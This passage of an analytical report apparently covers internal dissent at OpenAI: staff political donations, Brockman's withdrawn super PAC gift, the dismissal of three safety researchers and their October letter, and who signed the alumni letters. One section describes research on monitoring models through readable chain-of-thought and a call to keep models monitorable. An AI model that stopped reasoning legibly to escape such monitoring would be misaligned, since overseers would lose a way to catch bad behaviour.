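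The remaining donations came from a few dozen people at most. They are evidence that these donors held their views strongly, since their names were public and their company's president was on the other side, but not evidence of what most of the staff thought. The split was also not simply between workers and bosses, since Altman gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced a bill to regulate AI development, and OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000.

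The donations are also the best evidence of overlap between current staff and alumni. Daniel Ziegler, now a researcher at Anthropic, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, the committee Cerón Uribe supported. He is almost certainly the Daniel Ziegler who organized the Right to Warn letter with Kokotajlo. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, gave to Public First, another committee that backed Bores. WIRED reported that Guardrails Alliance also took money from former OpenAI employees. But there is no public evidence that these donors coordinated, and people who want AI regulated will often pick the same candidates without talking to each other.

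### Brockman cancels a $25 million gift

Brockman's donations had become awkward for OpenAI by June. On June 1, the company published a blog post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already shown to employees. OpenAI said in the post that it had never given money to a super PAC and that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI," it wrote.

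OpenAI was not entirely separate from the super PAC Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quoted a company spokesperson who acknowledged that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had been consulted when the super PAC was starting up, but said he was not currently involved. Lehane had told reporters that he disliked some of the group's tactics.

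At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he did not plan to give the remaining $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credited the staff with his decision, drawing on messages from OpenAI's internal chat.

"Forced" may be too strong. Brockman had also faced much criticism from outside OpenAI, and Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, described an "intense backlash" without limiting it to employees. But some researchers had openly criticized the super PAC, and Brockman explained himself to the staff, which suggests that their anger was at least part of the distraction. They most likely helped to change his mind. His decision did not affect the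 $25 million that he and his wife had already given.

Employees also claimed a wider influence, telling Curi (2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*) that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's policies depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology." People close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to public anger about AI and now expected some regulation whatever they did. The staff's influence is hard to separate from these other pressures.

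The researchers had unusual power because the best of them were scarce. Rival companies had offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and one OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to take safety seriously to keep them. In November 2023, the staff's ability to leave had helped bring Altman back. By 2026, some employees were using the same advantage to argue with the leaders they had helped bring back. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

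Most alumni never had this kind of influence. They had already resigned, so they could no longer threaten to leave, and in 2024 many of them still had equity that OpenAI could put at risk.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor an AI model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. If models stop reasoning in readable text, supervisors lose one of their best ways to catch bad behavior. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing," according to the letter the three later published.

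Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked the evaluation group METR to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." It later told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not describe any of them. What outsiders know about the particular accusations comes from the researchers themselves, in social media posts and in the letter they published on October 8, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter contains Korbak, Wang and Balesni's replies:

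| Accusation or rumor | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR, which he says OpenAI told him orally | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood. |
| Balesni shared material improperly with people outside OpenAI | He was working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable. Board members and top executives knew, he checked with his managers, and he removed sensitive details first. |
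| Wang opened an executive's email, which she says was the reason OpenAI gave her | The executive had given her access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. |
| They leaked information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model being harder to monitor | They did not, and they don't know who did. The article damaged their own work on an agreement between companies. |
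| They were involved with a shared memo at board level | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake. |
| They told the press about their dismissals | They did not, and would have preferred to stay out of the news. |

Some of these replies would be easy to check. OpenAI should have a record of Wang's request to the IT department, and the executive would know how quickly she reported opening the message. Directors and senior managers could confirm whether they supported Balesni's work. Nobody has publicly confirmed or contradicted these details.

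Korbak's case is harder to judge because it depends on what the rules were. OpenAI said the three had broken "clear policies," while Korbak said the company was making up its policies for the investigation as it went along. Both could be partly right. OpenAI surely had general confidentiality rules, but they may not have specified how much an employee should share with an investigator the company itself had brought in.

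OpenAI may have had evidence it could not publish without exposing confidential information or inviting a lawsuit. But it had accused three named people of misconduct, and readers could not check the accusation. The researchers' version is more detailed and therefore more useful, but it may not be complete, because they would naturally leave out anything that made them look bad.

The motive is even less certain. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's response on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." News of the dismissals broke a day after reports of Brockman's reversal, and Curi took it as a signal that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent. The timing alone is weak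 evidence of a connection. OpenAI said it had acted after an investigation, which would presumably have begun before Brockman spoke to the staff, and none of the accusations the three described concerned political donations.

The three dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for all of them. People who worked with outside evaluators knew that colleagues had lost their jobs over the handling of information, but not what those colleagues had done wrong. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

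### The letter of October 8

The three addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. The best known is the Safety and Security Committee, which the OpenAI Foundation says covers safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI."

They made three recommendations:

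1. OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. Altman had said on September 12 that independent evaluators would get continuing access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see.
2. OpenAI should keep its most advanced models monitorable. As long as it relies on monitoring for safety, it should not go ahead with changes that make monitoring harder.
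3. OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that employees can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and should set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organizations.

Following the recommendation on monitoring could require OpenAI to give up the most, because a model that is harder to monitor might also be faster or more capable. The three quoted Pachocki, who had said publicly that the ability to monitor models was fragile and getting worse. At least one senior executive therefore shared their worry, though that does not mean he would accept their rule.

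Clear rules for outside contacts would have far fewer drawbacks and would help both sides. Employees would know what they could share, and OpenAI could more easily show that someone had broken the rules. The Right to Warn signers had asked for something similar in 2024. Their successors already had auditors to talk to but did not know how much they were free to say.

The letter was otherwise quite different from the alumni's earlier campaigns. The three did not mention equity, nonprofit control or the restructuring. They wrote warmly about OpenAI, called its investigation with outside auditors one of their proudest achievements, and asked the company to share the letter widely among staff.

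They closed by urging their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission, adding, "As we know, OpenAI is nothing without its people." Employees had posted the same slogan in November 2023 to bring Altman back. None of the three seems to have worked at OpenAI then. Wang had been an intern in 2019 and returned in 2025, Balesni was helping to start the safety organization Apollo Research in 2023, and Korbak came from Anthropic. They had picked up the slogan from the company's culture and used it to defend employees against management.

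### Whether earlier alumni helped

It is not known whether earlier alumni, their lawyers or the advocacy groups helped the three researchers. Korbak and colleagues did not name any of them in the letter, and neither did the main press reports that week. This is only weak evidence that the researchers acted alone, because people who have just lost their jobs often consult a lawyer or former colleagues without saying so publicly.

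Wang connected their case to earlier ones in general terms, writing that they were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances." She may have had Leopold Aschenbrenner in mind, since OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak in 2024 and he too attributed his firing to his safety concerns. The comparison does not show that anyone from those earlier cases was helping her.

Some of the professional ties were older. Wang had interned on the policy research team when Miles Brundage worked there. OpenAI had appointed Paul Christiano, a former member of its safety staff, to the nonprofit's board in September, and he was also joining the Safety and Security Committee, so the letter was addressed partly to him. He received it as an overseer of the company, and there is no evidence that he took the researchers' side.

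Wang also called on current employees to "take a stand now." Several Anthropic employees had done so a month earlier, when they publicly endorsed the concerns of their colleague Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety. Forlini reported that OpenAI's staff were still arguing about the dismissals, but no petition or threat to resign had emerged by October 9. In its statement that day, OpenAI defended its decision and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust."

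## Who signed what, and how far the signers speak for others

None of the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 had signed any of the documents in which earlier alumni made their case. The four main documents were the Right to Warn letter from June 2024, the court brief and the letter to the attorneys general, both from April 2025, and the letter to OpenAI from August 2025. Eighteen former employees signed at least one of these four.

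| Former employee | Years at OpenAI | Work there | Right to Warn | Court brief | Letter to attorneys general | August 2025 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | 2018–2023 | Research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2022–2024 | Governance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steven Adler | 2020–2024 | Safety research | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gretchen Krueger | 2019–2024 | Policy | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
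| Girish Sastry | 2019–2024 | Policy research | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| William Saunders | About 2021–2024 | Superalignment | Yes | Yes | | |
| Carroll Wainwright | 2021–2024 | Alignment | Yes | Yes | | |
| Rosie Campbell | 2021–2024 | Policy, AGI Readiness | | Yes | | Yes |
| Page Hedley | 2017–2018 | Policy and ethics | | | Yes | Yes |
| Scott Aaronson | 2022–2024 | Safety research | | | Yes | Yes |
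| Neil Chowdhury | Until 2024 or earlier | Not stated | | Yes | | |
| Todor Markov | Until 2024 or earlier | Research | | Yes | | |
| Richard Ngo | Until 2024 | Governance | | Yes | | |
| Jeffrey Wu | 2019 or earlier–2024 | Safety research | | Yes | | |
| Ryan Lowe | 2019–2024 | Safety research | | | Yes | |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2018–2020 | Not stated | | | Yes | |
| Anish Tondwalkar | 2023–2024 | Not stated | | | Yes | |
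| Daniel Ziegler | 2018–2021 | Engineering | Yes | | | |

The names for the Right to Warn letter and the letter to the attorneys general come from the published texts. For the brief, Goldman and NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform* list the same 12 people. VentureBeat left Wainwright out of its summary of the Right to Warn signers, and the forum post *11 former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief* undercounts the brief's signers by one in its title.

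Encode counted nine "former OpenAI team members" among the signers of the August letter. One was evidently Helen Toner, who had been a director, not an employee. The table lists the other eight.

### How much the lists overlap

Twelve former employees joined the brief and ten signed the letter to the attorneys general. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry did both, which makes 17 people in total. Fortune noted the overlap when the letter came out, less than two weeks after the brief. The Right to Warn letter adds only Ziegler to the 17, and the August letter adds nobody.

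Ten people signed more than one document. Hilton and Kokotajlo signed all four, and Adler, Krueger and Sastry signed all three from 2025. Saunders, Wainwright, Campbell, Hedley and Aaronson signed two each. The signatures add up to 35, almost twice the number of people who signed.

By August 2025 the campaign was therefore drawing on former employees who had already come forward. Hardly any of them signed its more technical documents. Hedley was the only former employee to sign the May 2025 follow-up by Not For Private Gain (2025), and none signed its September 2026 review.

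Someone who didn't sign a document didn't necessarily disagree with it. Markov joined the brief but not the letter to the attorneys general, and his job at Anthropic would have made it harder for the letter's organizers to show that they were independent of OpenAI's competitors. It is not known whether anyone asked him to sign.

Four current and two former OpenAI employees also signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously. The total is therefore between 18 and 24, depending on how many of these six later signed something under their own name. Adler, Campbell, Ngo and Wu were all still at OpenAI in June 2024, so any of them could have been among the four current employees, though there is no evidence that they were.

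Four of the 12 signers of the 2025 brief are known to have signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter, but the real number could be as high as ten because some of the letter's signers were anonymous. We also can't tell whether the anonymous signers worked on safety, or whether the four who were employees at the time ever left.

### Were they departing safety staff?

"Departing safety staff" fits most but not all of the signers. Twelve of the 18 are known to have left in 2024. Seven of the ten who signed the letter to the attorneys general left that year. Hilton left in 2023, Ziegler in 2021, Stiennon in 2020 and Hedley in 2018.

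Hedley, one of the letter's main authors, fits the label "former safety staff" least well. The Associated Press described Hedley as a former policy and ethics adviser, which is close to safety work, but Hedley left before OpenAI had a for-profit arm. Hedley was therefore not part of the 2024 departures, despite being one of the people who did most to organize the alumni in 2025.

It is also unclear whether all the signers worked on safety. Goldman wrote that most of the brief's signers had titles related to safety and alignment research or policy, and The Decoder described a mix of research leads, policy leads and technical staff. *Not for Private Gain* lists its signers' years at OpenAI but not their jobs.

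Many departing safety staff signed none of the four documents. Of the ten best-known people who left in 2024, six later signed at least one under their own names: Saunders, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Ngo, Adler and Campbell. Sutskever, Leike, Brundage and Aschenbrenner did not, so the named signers do not include the leaders of Superalignment or AGI Readiness.

Leike and Brundage signed nothing, but both criticized the restructuring in public. Leike called it "not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI," according to The Decoder, and Brundage warned that the nonprofit was gradually losing control. They therefore shared some of the signers' concerns, and other non-signers may have too without saying so.

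### Compared with the staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, about 97 percent, demanded Altman's return. By contrast, the 18 named alumni were less than 4 percent of former employees, based on a mid-2024 public list of more than 500 former staff who might have signed exit agreements. The pool of former employees has grown since. The four current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter were about half a percent of the previous autumn's staff. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees at some point in 2024, and their share of that total would be smaller.

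These percentages are not really comparable. The 2023 letter went around a single company during a crisis, and nearly everyone there must have seen it. Former employees were scattered, and nobody has said how many the organizers approached. If 18 people signed, that would suggest much wider support if the organizers had asked 20 people than if they had asked 500.

The staff wanted the nonprofit's board to give way to Altman, while the alumni who wrote to the attorneys general wanted it to be strong enough to resist him.

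No lawyer is known to have advised the 2023 signers, who wrote and circulated their letter over a few days. The alumni had legal help from Lessig on the brief and from Hedley and Whitmer on the letter to the attorneys general. This difference fits each group's approach. The staff were threatening to leave, which would work only if hundreds of them joined in. The alumni no longer worked at OpenAI, so they relied on evidence and legal arguments, for which a dozen people with the right experience can be enough.

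In 2023, most employees also had a financial interest in signing, because of the planned share sale. Alumni who signed in June 2024 could not be fired, but they risked a confidentiality dispute with OpenAI, which still controlled when they could sell their units. That risk was lower by 2025, after the company had eased its rules on share sales, and it varied from person to person.

A former employee's signature is therefore usually better evidence of conviction than a signature on the staff letter. Critics also stood to gain press attention and the respect of colleagues in AI safety, but those gains probably would not outweigh a large holding of OpenAI equity.

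### Who signed on both sides

Campbell is the only named person documented as signing both the 2023 letter and an alumni document. She testified that she signed the letter in support of Altman to keep the staff from ending up at Microsoft. By her account, she wanted to preserve OpenAI in 2023 and hold it to its mission in 2025, so she could sign both without changing her mind about the mission.

Others probably signed the letter too. Adler, Krueger, Sastry, Aaronson, Lowe, Wainwright, Ngo and Wu were all at OpenAI in November 2023, and by the Monday night only 23 employees had not signed, so it would be surprising if none of the eight had. But the overall signing rate of 97 percent can't be applied to each of them, because safety staff seem to have signed less often than their colleagues. Kokotajlo and Saunders, for example, were both missing from the press copy of the letter.

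The anonymous former employee who told Obsolete about having signed in 2023 may or may not be one of the 18.

### Do a few signers prove anything?

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes current and former employees of AI companies as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public." The alumni who signed it did not claim to be typical, and their claim depends on what insiders know rather than on how many of them agree.

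A few signers are enough to prove some claims but not others. Kokotajlo and documents were enough to establish that OpenAI had threatened people's equity. Twelve witnesses can show that OpenAI used its nonprofit structure to recruit at least some of its staff. But Lessig also wrote in the brief that the restructuring would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had relied on OpenAI's commitments, as NBC San Diego reported. Twelve people can't show how many colleagues had joined because of those commitments or felt betrayed.

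The 2023 letter is weak evidence that many staff did not care about the mission. Nearly all the staff were willing to force out the directors whose job was to guard it, but Campbell cared about the mission and still signed.

The signers also selected themselves. People angry enough to sign a letter are more critical than those who left on good terms, and the lists leave out almost everyone who stayed. Campbell testified that when OpenAI closed her AGI readiness team, about half its members left the company instead of taking other jobs there. The rest presumably stayed, and some of them may have shared her worries but thought they could do more good from inside.

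Because the signers chose to take part, their views are a poor guide to what former employees think on average. That choice has much less bearing on whether their claims are true, and OpenAI could have answered those claims with documents or its own witnesses.

### Did they all come from one circle?

Many of the signers had worked together, and most came from a community that takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that people at OpenAI who focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized." If he was right, the signers came largely from a minority that was losing arguments inside the company, and their letters might reflect that group's assumptions more than anything OpenAI had done wrong.

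Much of their 2025 case doesn't assume that AGI is close or dangerous, because a charity has to follow its stated purpose either way. People with no obvious tie to AI safety supported that argument. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School, Katharina Pistor of Columbia Law School and Joan Neal of NETWORK, a Catholic social justice lobby, signed *Not for Private Gain*. The Nobel-winning physicists Giorgio Parisi and Sheldon Glashow signed the August letter.

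Support from these outsiders shows that the argument had wider appeal, but they hadn't worked at OpenAI, so they could not confirm what the alumni said had happened there.

The alumni also had different reasons for signing. Stiennon wrote in a statement published by Obsolete that OpenAI "may one day build technology that could get us all killed." Hedley expressed concern to the Associated Press about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created." Someone who finds Stiennon's fear far-fetched could still share Hedley's concern.

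### Rival employers and OpenAI equity

OpenAI answered both April documents by pointing to former employees who now worked at Anthropic. As far as is publicly known, that objection applies to at most two of the 18: Markov and, by 2026, almost certainly Ziegler.

The conflict-of-interest objection deserves some weight where it applies. An Anthropic employee such as Markov may benefit if OpenAI has trouble raising money. OpenAI also hinted at a double standard, since Anthropic is itself a public benefit corporation. In a footnote, *Not for Private Gain* accepts that a commercial company might be able to build AGI responsibly, but argues that OpenAI promised a higher standard and repeatedly benefited from being a charity. This answers the charge of a double standard, but Markov may still have an interest in helping his employer.

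OpenAI equity is a conflict of interest, but it mostly gave signers a reason not to sign. Markov, for example, stood to lose money if Musk won. The alumni also asked the attorneys general to keep the profit caps, which Altman had told Congress applied to employees as well as investors. Any signer who still held units was therefore asking to limit their own possible gains.

Equity also gave former employees a reason to stay quiet, so critics who held it are more credible, and the silence of other holders reveals less about their views. But the signers of the 2024 and April 2025 open letters did not list their holdings beside their names, so readers can't tell how much most of them stood to lose. Hedley probably had no employee equity at stake, having left before OpenAI had any to offer.

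### Where the repeat signers went

Several of the ten repeat signers moved to research organizations and universities:

- **Kokotajlo** runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, in April 2025.
- **Hilton** was executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, when he signed the August 2025 letter.
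- **Krueger** was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, at the same time.
- **Hedley** was a senior adviser at the Forecasting Research Institute in May 2025, according to Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*.
- **Aaronson**, a theoretical computer scientist, went back to the University of Texas at Austin.

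Most of these positions date from 2025, and some may have changed since. Adler, Campbell and Sastry gave only their years at OpenAI when they signed the August letter, and Saunders and Wainwright did not sign it. The repeat signers' five known employers are all different, and none competes with OpenAI.

No alumni association, mailing list or regular meeting is known to exist. The Right to Warn signers had a website with a contact address. *Not for Private Gain* also had a website, but by September 2026 its posts came from the staff of Encode and LASST. Lessig filed a single brief for all 12 people on it, so they must have been in touch at least through him.

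A private group chat or mailing list would leave no public trace, so there may have been one.
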